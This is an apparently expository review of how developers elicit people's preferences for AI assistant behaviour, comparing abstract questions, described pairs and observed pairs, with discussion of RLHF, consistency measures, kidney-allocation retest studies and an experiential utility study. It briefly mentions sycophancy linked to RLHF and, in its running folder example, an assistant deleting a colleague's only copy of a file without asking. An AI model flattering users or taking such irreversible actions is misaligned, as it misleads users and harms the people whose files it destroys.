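# Comparing AI behaviours people have seen and asking them hypothetical questions as ways to learn their preferences

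## Three ways of asking people how an AI system should behave

Developers of AI assistants have to decide how the assistants should behave, including how cautious to be, how much to say, and when to stop and check. To find out what people want, they mostly either ask in words, through a survey or a settings page, or show a person two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that most providers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend heavily on such comparisons. One argument for showing people behaviour is that they judge it more consistently than they answer hypothetical questions. Developers who train on people's choices in these comparisons also tend to assume that the choices measure what people value.

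An example helps distinguish the three methods. A user tells an assistant to tidy a folder she shares with colleagues. In run A, the assistant asks before each deletion. In run B, it deletes whatever looks redundant and then reports what it did.

A developer who wants to know her preference could ask an abstract question, which is about behaviour in general, such as whether an assistant should ask before acting. The developer could also describe each run in a sentence and have her pick one (a described pair), or have her watch both runs and then pick (an observed pair). The abstract question and the described pair are both hypothetical questions, because she has not seen the behaviour they concern.

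Her answers may differ. She might say yes to the abstract question because asking first sounds polite, then choose run B after watching run A ask for the fourteenth time whether it can delete a duplicate. Seeing the behaviour may have taught her what she really wanted, but other things also changed between her two answers.

### Five differences at once

| | Abstract question | Described pair | Observed pair |
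|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gives | a description of what she wants | a choice | a choice |
| Scope | assistants in general | this folder | this folder |
| Access to the behaviour | imagined | imagined, from a text | seen |
| Presentation | one policy, singly | two runs, side by side | two runs, side by side |
| Consequences for the user | none | usually none | real, if the files are hers |

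The last row has exceptions, because an observed pair does not always have consequences for the person choosing. A paid rater who watches a recording of somebody else's folder, for example, loses nothing when the AI deletes the wrong file.

Any one of these differences might change people's answers on its own, and research well outside AI provides evidence for some of them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes an experiment in which the economists Holt and Laury compared people's choices between gambles with real and hypothetical payoffs. People avoided risk more when the money was real. They also grew more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when the money was real. The side-by-side format also affects people's answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding of preference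 reversal, in which people choose option A over option B directly but rate B higher on a numerical scale.

Studies of AI systems usually vary several of the five together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. The same people then held conversations in which they rated answers from up to four models to their opening prompt. In the second task, they were judging particular cases instead of general ones, behaviour they had seen instead of imagined, and rival answers to one prompt instead of attributes. If the two measures disagree, researchers cannot tell from the design alone which of these changes is responsible.

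Ellis and Huang (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They had people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries on their behalf. One agent received the choices and another received the instructions, and the experimenters checked how well each predicted the person's decisions in 13 new pairs. Either agent's decisions could determine the person's bonus, so both the choices and the instructions could affect how much money the person received. Nobody watched an AI system do anything, so seeing AI behaviour could not explain any difference in the results. The comparison still combines two differences, though, because people made choices about particular lotteries but wrote instructions that had to cover lotteries in general.

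Moving away from abstract questions does not always improve the data either. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed ways of measuring people's attitudes to risk and advised against relying on hypothetical choices between particular gambles, because the results varied with the method and the context. They were more hopeful about asking a general question. In a survey of about 22,000 people in Germany, asking respondents how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall inclination. Risk is a special subject, so the result may not carry over to AI assistants. But it suggests that asking people to choose between two described options can work less well than asking them a general question. Studies that treat "hypothetical" as a single condition to compare with "observed" may miss this difference.

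In the folder case, how much work the developer has to do depends on why an observed pair helps. If the benefit comes from choosing between particular options, two written sentences could provide it with almost no effort. But if people need to see the behaviour, the developer has to run the assistant both ways and have someone watch.

### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and values

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, such as "Assistants should ask first." She might rate the importance of something, rank a list of attributes or write her preference in her own words. A revealed preference is what somebody else infers from her choices or from her ratings of particular items. Clatterbuck and colleagues define it as the preference that best explains a user's actual behaviour. For example, the user who picked run B may prefer assistants to act without asking, but there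 are other possible explanations for her choice.

Writers disagree about whether a choice between written options counts as a stated or a revealed preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies language models rather than people, describes a protocol that counts an answer to "which of these two values is more important?" as stated and an action chosen in a written dilemma as revealed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), who also study models, reject that usage in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They hold that a choice reveals a preference only if the chooser faces its consequences, so they made each model carry out the task it had picked, and they class even a detailed trolley problem as hypothetical. By that standard, a paid rater who compares two recordings would not reveal a preference either. The broader usage is more convenient for discussing training data, but it covers choices with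 very different stakes.

A value is something a person endorses on reflection as a reason for choosing. Suppose again that the user picks run B. She may have picked it because it finished sooner, because run A's questions irritated her, or because she believes an assistant ought to take responsibility for a job and not hand it back in pieces. Only the last reason looks like a value, and her click doesn't show which reason she had. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values, which are what people really care about, from preferences, which depend on their current understanding of the options. She might stop preferring run B when she learns that it deleted a colleague's only copy of a file, even though what she cares about hasn't changed.

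Choices still have some value as evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about all three. On this view, developers can use preferences as proxies for values but should not make them the target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes revealed preferences from instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values as things an AI system might follow. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) restates three problems with revealed preferences: people want some things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and they adapt their wants to their circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person clicking on a link that neither benefits them nor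 reflects their values.

The distinction matters because of what happens to the choices afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards behaviour that people's comparisons favour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out its three parts. People compare pairs of outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to assign each output a number. Developers then adjust the original model towards outputs with high numbers, with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from its starting point. If a person shown two answers to a prompt $x$ prefers $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$, the reward model should learn a function $r$ for which

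$$r(x, y^{+}) > r(x, y^{-}).$$

People choose between two answers without having to rate either one. Each answer's score comes from the pattern of choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks one answer over the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this procedure depends on three assumptions: that each person has a preference about the output, that the comparison captures it, and that pooling people who disagree recovers the right signal. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a superficial liking the same way. If the user's choice of run B enters a training set, the data won't show whether she was defending a principle or wanted to go home. They also note that critics have linked the method to sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or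 flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Where the consistency claim comes from

In this field, the idea that comparisons are more consistent can be traced to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Others had already trained agents on people's comparisons in simpler settings. The paper showed that the method could work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games, with a manageable amount of human time.

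Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 answers, the researchers trained an agent that did nearly as well on the robot tasks as one trained on the true reward. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

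Christiano and colleagues say they collected comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". This comes from a passage on the effects of removing or replacing parts of their method. They add that it held especially for the robot tasks and for new behaviours such as the backflip. In the paper's introduction, they make the slightly weaker claim that comparisons were easier for people "in some domains".

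The claim therefore contrasts choosing between two things with giving each a numerical score. A rater who gives a clip seven out of ten has watched it, just as a rater who compares two clips has watched both. In the folder case, the user could say which run was better or mark each run out of ten. Either way, she is judging particular behaviour she has seen, and the consequences for her are the same. The claim does not address the difference between seeing behaviour and imagining it, and Christiano and colleagues did not test hypothetical questions.

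The paper also reported no figure for consistency. In the experiment that comes closest to testing it, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human raters and gave either comparisons or exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither kind of feedback was reliably better on the Atari games. The paper attributes the robot result to rewards varying widely in scale, which makes exact scores hard for a network to fit. The experiment cannot show anything about human consistency, because the program made no errors in either format.

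The paper contains little about human error. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, the 10% chance of a random answer in their model of the rater. On most of the Atari games, human feedback did as well as the program's comparisons or slightly worse, and the researchers suggest that inconsistency between contractors may be one reason.

The contractors followed instructions rather than their own wishes. For one robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the centre was. For the space-shooting games, they had to treat hitting enemy ships as good and getting hit as very bad. They also had to play each Atari game for five minutes first, and to judge only what they saw in the clip. If a developer did the same with the folder, telling the user that the better run is the one that leaves fewer duplicates, her answers might become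 very regular. They would show that she can apply a rule, but not whether she would answer as regularly if her only guide were what she wants from an assistant.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of RLHF, make a claim closer to the one people make now. They concede that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that stable preferences probably lie behind many judgments where one output is clearly better. They give no measurement to support this, and they expect less stability where the judgment depends on values or involves something unfamiliar. Deciding whether an assistant may delete a colleague's files without asking is arguably such a judgment.

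One question is whether people give more consistent answers about behaviour they have seen than about behaviour they have to imagine, and if so, which of the five differences is responsible. Another is whether their choices measure their values. Answering the first question would not answer the second, because the user could pick run B every time just for its speed.

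## What it means for preference data to be consistent

A developer who calls the folder user's choices consistent could mean that the user picks the same run when asked again next week, that her choices among several runs fit a single ranking, that her answer stays the same when the question's format changes, or that her past choices predict her next ones. A way of asking that improves one of these may not improve the others.

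### Four measures and their chance levels

The table gives a common measure for each property, along with the score that somebody would get by answering at random.

| Property | Measure | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retest stability | how often a repeated question gets the same answer | 50% with two options and two occasions |
| Transitivity | how often three choices among three options form a cycle | 25% |
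| Agreement between formats | how often the option a person chooses is also the one they rate higher | 50% if there are no ties |
| Predictive accuracy | how often a model of earlier choices predicts a later one | 50%, or more if one answer is common |

Researchers measure retest stability in two ways that give different numbers. If they ask a question twice, they can report how often the two answers match. If they ask it many times, they often report the share of the more frequent answer instead. A coin-flipper beats 50% on that measure, because tosses seldom split exactly evenly and whichever side comes up more counts as the usual answer. For an even number of repeats $n$, the coin-flipper's expected score is

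$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2},$$

which comes to about 62% over ten repeats and 59% over twenty. People who do have a preference also look steadier on this measure. If the user picks run B on 86% of occasions, each time independently, any two of her answers will match only about 76% of the time ($0.86^2 + 0.14^2$).

For ratings, researchers often use kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

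$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so random answers score about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a single annotator rated a set of AI-generated images again after six months. The annotator's scores were moderately stable, with a kappa of 0.54 in a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

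To test transitivity in the folder case, the developer needs a third run, such as a run C in which the assistant lists everything it wants to delete and asks once. The user compares A with B, B with C, and C with A. Her three choices have eight possible combinations. Six fit some ranking, and the other two (25%) are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

A cycle doesn't prove that her preferences go round in a circle, though. Suppose she has a firm ranking but picks the wrong run with probability $e$ on each comparison. She will produce a cycle if she gets only the comparison between her best and worst runs wrong, or if she gets both of the others wrong and that one right. The total probability is

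$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

At an error rate of 14%, that gives a cycle about 12% of the time, roughly half the coin-flipper's rate.

When people judge a large number of items, researchers can infer a ranking from each person's choices and count how many of the choices fit it. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) applies this method to five evaluators who compared AI-written texts meant to rebut a claim. Between 83% and 89% of each evaluator's choices fitted that evaluator's own ranking. Random choices would also fit more than 50% of the time, because the ranking is inferred from the same choices it is tested against, and each evaluator saw only 170 of the 8,385 possible pairs for a claim. The evaluators' choices were significantly more consistent than random ones in 34 of 45 combinations of evaluator, claim and quality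 criterion. In the other 11, despite the high percentages, their choices were not clearly more consistent than random ones.

Agreement between formats means that answers which should carry the same information match, such as a choice between two replies and a separate rating of each. Preference reversal is a failure of this agreement. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings with rankings of AI responses and found that one AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave conflicting answers 58% of the time. For human annotators, the study pooled three people's answers before looking for conflicts, so its human results describe small groups, whose pooled answers can conflict even if each person's own answers are consistent.

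Ellis and Huang used predictive accuracy in their lottery experiment. The chance level for this measure depends on how lopsided the choices are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people chose between two AI answers to their own queries, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Existing automatic evaluators predicted 59–60% of the choices, but always guessing the more common choice would have scored about the same. Predictive accuracy also has a ceiling. If the user picks run B 86% of the time and otherwise switches at random, no model can do better than 86% on that question.

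### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose the user picks run A over run B because she worries about losing a colleague's file. She picks B over C because B finishes without her, while C waits for her answer. Then she picks C over A because C interrupts her once and A interrupts her fourteen times. A week later she makes the same three choices for the same reasons.

Suppose a person prefers run A to run B, B to C, and C to A, and makes the same three choices a week later. Her retest stability is 100%, but she has failed the transitivity test both times. A developer who gives each run a utility score can reproduce at most two of her choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Looking up what she chose the first week would predict all three.

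Her colleague ranks the runs A, B, C one week and C, B, A the next. His answers never form a cycle, but every one of them reverses in the second week. If the developer pooled the two weeks, the colleague would look indifferent between all three runs, even though he had a definite order of preference each week.

None of the four measures would detect that somebody understood the question differently from the person asking it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative. That annotator may score very well on a retest, but a developer who wanted to know about emotional support would learn nothing from the annotator's answers.

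### Agreement between different people

All the measures so far concern one person's consistency. Agreement between people is separate, since everyone in a group can have stable preferences while the group is evenly split. Papers on training data that report any measure of consistency tend to report agreement between people, but often even that is missing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no figure for agreement.

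People seem to agree more when they compare than when they rate. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both ways. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 with single ratings. Part of the reason may be that people use scales differently. One annotator gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%, and annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Comparisons remove that difference, because a harsh marker and a generous one can still pick the same winner. This gives some support to the idea that Christiano and colleagues put forward without giving numbers, but it concerns panels of people and doesn't show that any one person's judgments were steadier from week to week.

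The answer options affect these figures too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), raters comparing AI-generated research ideas could call a tie. Two raters gave the same answer in 44.0% of cases and directly contradicted each other in 10%. If they had chosen at random among "first", "tie" and "second", they would have matched 33% of the time and avoided contradiction 78% of the time, so avoiding contradiction 90% of the time is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that two annotators' ratings fell within one point of each other in 78–84% of cases, depending on what they were rating. On its five-point scale, random ratings would do that 52% of the time.

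### How an abstract question can be stable cheaply

If a developer asks a user how important it is that an assistant respects other people's files, she can say "very" today and "very" next month, because the question doesn't make her give anything up. She can also say "very" about speed. She doesn't have to decide how much of one she would trade for the other until respecting the files means answering fourteen prompts, and people are less consistent about that decision.

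A person who is asked the same question twice may remember her first answer. Abstract questions are short and easy to recognise, and many people have a slogan ready for them ("it should always ask first"), so a retest may measure her memory of the slogan. Researchers can hide a repeated pair of behaviours among dozens of similar pairs and swap the options from left to right, but they can't do much to disguise a repeated question about how much honesty matters.

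However, people's answers to abstract questions are not always stable. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study of public opinion by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. So a high retest score for an abstract question might reflect a firm priority or a remembered phrase, and a low one might mean that the person had never thought about the question.

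### Retesting choices between two patients

The most thorough retest evidence on pairwise choice comes from medicine. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. A short table listed facts about each patient, such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants chose from these descriptions, without watching an AI system allocate a kidney, and had nothing at stake.

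The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and people could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, so someone in Study Two could face the same choice twenty times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the rows of the table to make the repeats harder to spot. Many recruits dropped out. The results cover only the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 answers, half the number requested, and people who complete that much of a survey may answer more consistently than most.

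Three of the six repeated pairs in Study Two were easy, meaning that nearly everyone favoured the same patient. People gave their more frequent answer at least 99% of the time on these pairs, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time on the three contested pairs, which split participants. Someone answering at random would have scored about 59% over twenty repeats, so most people were much more consistent than chance. But individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the contested pairs, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six. In Study One, people again scored about 99% on the easy pairs. The researchers had meant three other pairs to be contested, but only one really split the participants, and on that pair people gave their more frequent answer 89.7% of the time.

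Each person's choices can be stable even when people disagree with each other. For one pair of patients, the choices across all answers split almost evenly, 52.9% to 47.1%, but the average person chose the same patient 86.4% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for explanations of the wavering. Misclicks don't seem to account for it, because people in Study Two had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't fit well either, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. For one contested pair, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and usual ones took 9.1 seconds. Having too much to compare isn't the whole explanation, because one of the easy pairs differed on five features, as did all three contested pairs, and its stability was 99.0%.

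Closeness was a better predictor of stability. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The smaller the gap between two patients' scores, the less stable the person's answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability on the contested pairs. This is partly circular, because the choices used to estimate the weights included the repeated pairs. If someone kept switching between two patients, the switching would pull those patients' estimated scores together.

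Some of what looks like inconsistency here may be indifference. If the user doesn't mind whether the assistant works like run A or run B, she can pick A one time and B the next without changing her view. Boerstler and colleagues note that this is less comfortable when choosing who gets a kidney, because the patients care about the outcome even if the person choosing is indifferent.

The researchers also used the non-repeated pairs to measure stability. For each session, they trained a model on one person's answers and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, against 73.4% for models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions. This comparison probably understates how consistent people are, because the session models were trained on at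 most 60 answers each. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to such small samples, since even a simulated participant who applied one fixed rule every time produced session models that agreed only 88.6% of the time.

### Changed minds and noisy answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of the same question, with eight facts about each patient. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but the reported results cover only the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in each session, so these participants judged each pair six to ten times. Random answers would give a consistency score of about 66% over six repeats.

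People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The researchers had designed the six pairs to vary in difficulty. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. A harder kind had two features on each side and four that were equal, and the hardest had four on each side. Answers were more stable on the easiest pairs than on either harder kind, even though the pairs with two features on each side gave people fewer differences to think about. Stability seems to depend on how evenly the features are balanced, which agrees with the earlier study. The 2025 team also estimated each person's weights from non-repeated pairs only, which removes the circularity, and difficulty still predicted instability.

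A person might answer the same question differently because they have changed their mind or because their answers are noisy. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates these possibilities separately. In some simulations, a person's preferences change after a number of questions, for example by becoming simpler. With response noise, the preferences stay fixed but the answers vary, and they vary most when two options are close in value. With preference noise, the weights behind the preferences fluctuate from one question to the next.

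In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it rises with the difficulty of the pair, the number of features a person considers, and the time they spend deciding. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, since response noise would also produce it. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the choice gets closer to a coin toss as the two options' scores get closer.

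Better evidence is that agreement between models of two sessions fell slightly as the gap between the sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). If people's answers were only noisy, the models should have agreed about equally well whatever the gap. So some people's way of deciding probably did drift over these few days, but not by much.

The researchers also divided people at the median by how stable their answers to repeated pairs were and by how closely their session models agreed. The two largest groups were the 147 people who were stable on both measures and the 153 who were unstable on both. Over the sessions, people in the stable group relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, or getting tired and taking a shortcut, and the researchers say they can't tell which from choices alone. The unstable group showed a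 large cumulative shift in the weights they gave to different features. But this total adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only rise, and it would rise even for a person answering at random.

People who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights implied by their choices. The mismatch was largest in the two groups whose answers to the repeated pairs were most stable, apparently because they said that many features mattered but used only a few. The difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and it disappeared when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, it is an example of data that do well on a retest and worse on agreement between formats. Answers to pairs can also be stable because someone follows a simple rule, such as always giving the kidney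 to the patient with more dependents and ignoring the other seven facts.

Instability made people harder to predict. A model trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Noise would be enough to explain that gap, but not why the unstable group's errors became more common as more questions went by after training. This increase was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions the researchers tried, and it is another sign that preferences were changing and not just varying randomly. A language model trained on everybody's pooled answers had a smaller gap of 5 points between the two groups, but it made more errors for every group.

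Developers can't solve the problem by keeping only the easy pairs. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, developers learn the most about where a person's preference switches from close calls. If a user always prefers an assistant that keeps her colleagues' files to one that wipes the drive, the developer learns almost nothing about how many confirmations she will put up with. Methods that choose each new question by how much it is likely to reveal therefore often choose close calls. In the 2024 simulations, one such method still learned faster than random questioning when there was response noise. When the person's weights fluctuated, it kept its advantage only if the fluctuations were small.

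### Closeness when people can see the behaviour

The kidney studies used written descriptions, so they don't show whether people would be more consistent about behaviour they had seen. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some evidence from a small retest in which participants read both AI answers in full before choosing. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their model only on the "much better" pairs.

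The 68% is lower than the roughly 76% that a stability score of 86% would imply for two occasions, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that counted as a failure to repeat. Somebody answering at random on this five-point scale would land on the same side only 40% of the time. The difference between "slightly" and "much" could be chance, with 17 repeats out of 29 in one group and 34 out of 46 in the other, although it runs in the same direction as in the kidney data.

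People may give inconsistent answers even after reading the actual output. In conversation data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and the model's friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The person was rating a single reply, and the researchers were looking for inconsistent cases, so the example doesn't show how common such swings are.

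In Study Two, the stability of people's answers ranged from about 86% to over 99% depending on how close the two options were, even with the same format and the same people, so choosing between two options does not by itself make answers stable. This can distort comparisons between observed pairs and hypothetical questions. If the runs people watch differ more sharply than the ones they read about, watching will appear to make them more consistent, when the developer could have had the same improvement by describing two runs that were further apart.

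## Seeing a behaviour and imagining it

A fair test of whether seeing AI behaviour helps would give everyone the same pair of options and vary only whether people had seen them. For example, half the participants could watch runs A and B of the folder task while the other half read about them. The choice would then be equally close for both groups.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in somebody's choice, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels. People can report experienced utility as it happens or recall it afterwards, although their recollections contain systematic errors. People who have only read about the runs have to rely on predicted utility, which is how good or bad they expect an outcome to feel. Somebody who watches a recording has seen the behaviour but still has to predict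 what working with it would be like. The utility scores that developers fit to people's comparisons estimate decision utility, so they could predict a user's choices perfectly even if she regretted all of them.

Kahneman and Sugden (2005) give two reasons why people predict badly. People underestimate how far they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. A user who is asked whether she would mind confirming each deletion thinks about the confirmations. Once she uses the assistant every day, she may click through them without noticing. Watching a recording might not correct either error, since it also directs her attention to the confirmations and ends before she can get used to them.

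### An assistant that some people used and others imagined

Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, tested the difference directly with an automated assistant for PowerPoint 2003. When a user wanted to highlight a phrase, the assistant offered a toolbar of icons that each applied a ready-made combination of font, colour and style. She could click an icon and correct the result by hand if necessary, or ignore the toolbar and format the phrase herself.

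The researchers varied the number of icons in the toolbar (one, five or ten), how many of the four formatting steps the best icon saved (none, two or all four), and how easily the user could tell the styles apart. In the harder condition, they restricted the choice to seven shades of red and four similar fonts, so the user needed more help. This gave 18 possible outcomes (3 × 3 × 2).

An assistant has to guess which style the user wants, so its designers need to know how much she values a good suggestion compared with how much a bad one bothers her. They could not learn this from a ranking of these outcomes alone. Hui and Boutilier therefore gave the best outcome (one perfect icon, with easy styles) a utility of 1 and the worst (ten useless icons, with confusing styles) a utility of 0, and asked questions to place the others in between.

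Each question set a fixed interface against a mixture. With the fixed interface, the user would get the same kind of toolbar every time. With the mixture, she would get the best outcome in a proportion $p$ of her tasks and the worst in the rest, which has an expected utility of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

If she prefers the mixture, the fixed interface is worth less than $p$ to her. Suppose the fixed interface has five icons, the best of which saves two steps. She prefers the mixture at $p = 0.5$, the fixed interface at $p = 0.3$, and the mixture again at $p = 0.4$. The interface's utility is then between 0.3 and 0.4, and the researchers stop because they wanted each utility only to within 0.1.

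Thirteen people answered these questions from verbal descriptions and screenshots and imagined using each option repeatedly. Another eight tried both options before answering. They did ten highlighting tasks with the fixed interface and ten with the mixture. At $p = 0.7$, the mixture gave them the best toolbar seven times and the worst three times, in random order. Both groups chose between two particular options, whereas Ellis and Huang compared choices with written instructions.

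The imagined version took 30 minutes on average, and the experienced version took two hours, split over two sessions. People who did the tasks got tired early and needed breaks to avoid mixing up the options. The two groups' average utilities for the 18 outcomes differed significantly when tested together (p < 0.01), but only one outcome differed at the 5% level when tested separately. That outcome was a single useless icon shown to someone who could easily tell the styles apart.

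This is weak evidence. Running 18 separate tests at the 5% level should produce about one significant result by chance. The joint test avoids that problem, but it requires estimating how the utilities of all 18 outcomes vary together from only 21 people. Hui and Boutilier computed it with a pseudoinverse, a workaround for data that the usual formula cannot handle, so the p-value is probably less reliable than it looks. People's utilities also varied widely within both groups. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, some of the difference between them may come from who happened to be in each group.

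The study is the most direct comparison of imagined and experienced AI behaviour, but it provides even less evidence about consistency. Hui and Boutilier remark that people in the imagined group were "at times inconsistent" with their own earlier answers. They noticed this while running the sessions, but they don't report how often it happened or whether it also happened among the people who did the tasks. They also couldn't have measured whether people gave the same answer twice, because their procedure narrowed the range after each answer and never repeated a question.

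In Hui and Boutilier's study, people who did the tasks gave most outcomes higher utilities than those who imagined them, including toolbars that saved only half the steps. Hui and Boutilier think that people who only imagine repeated tasks don't appreciate how much effort the help saves. One exception was a ten-icon toolbar containing a perfect suggestion, shown to a user with confusing styles. It was worse than people had imagined, perhaps because they hadn't foreseen having to search for one shade of red among several.

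Hui and Boutilier believe that the experienced utilities are closer to people's true preferences, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot show this. To test it, they would have needed to compare both sets of answers with something else, such as whether people left the toolbar on over the following month.

Doing the tasks also taught people both what the toolbars were like to use and what it is like to get a good toolbar 70% of the time, which is hard to picture from a number. The researchers often had trouble explaining the imagined questions but had little need to explain the experienced ones. A developer who asks about runs A and B doesn't have to explain probabilities like this, so switching from imagining to experiencing might help less.

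### How much experience is enough

Two hours per person is too long for most purposes, so Hui and Boutilier tried two cheaper versions.

| What people did | People | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined both options in every question | 13 | 30 minutes |
| Had a training session, then imagined both options in every question | 9 | 30 minutes |
| Had the training session, used both options in five questions, then imagined the rest | 8 | 60 minutes |
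| Used both options in every question | 8 | 2 hours |

People in both cheaper versions found the questions easier to understand than people who had only imagined the outcomes. Taken together, their average utilities also differed from the imagining group's (p < 0.01 with training alone and p < 0.05 with the five experienced questions), although no single outcome differed significantly.

If the two-hour version is the standard, training alone moved people's answers in the wrong direction. People who had only the training gave most toolbars lower utilities than people who had only imagined them, whereas those who did all the tasks gave most of them higher ones. Hui and Boutilier suggest that people in the short session had enough time to learn how tedious it is to search a row of icons, but not enough to learn how much work good suggestions save. With the five experienced questions, which amounted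 to 100 highlighting tasks, the overall pattern came close to that of the full procedure in half the time. The researchers based this on how each group differed from the imagining group and did not test the two experienced groups against each other.

A developer could use this approach by letting people work with an assistant for an hour before asking them about described pairs. If the training result holds up, it is also a reason to be cautious about short clips. A user who watches only the first two minutes of run A sees several confirmations but may miss the one that saves a colleague's file. Christiano and colleagues used far shorter clips, but their raters applied simple rules that require very little viewing.

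More recent work on AI help also shows what people want before and after they try something. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles under time pressure. Each puzzle began with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent a second and by five cents for each move the AI made, and participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus. A third of them could press a button for help. Another third chose how many seconds of inactivity would pass before the AI stepped in. The rest had no help. Both kinds of help used the same algorithm to choose moves.

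Some of them still asked for features they had not seen. The researchers quote two button users who wanted the AI to step in when they were stuck, and one timer user who would have preferred a button. These three described quite accurately a behaviour they had never seen, apparently because they had noticed what their own version lacked. People may therefore not need to try both versions before they know what they want. But nobody then gave these three the other version, so it isn't known whether they would have liked it.

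The 22 people without help answered hypothetical questions about the help they would want. Fifteen asked for small hints, often no more than one move. Those who had help available took a little over six moves at a time, even though they paid for each one. Of the 12 unaided people who planned their moves systematically, 10 said they would want help only on request. But people who received help automatically on a timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who requested it with a button. That difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people had used the help or how much progress they had made.

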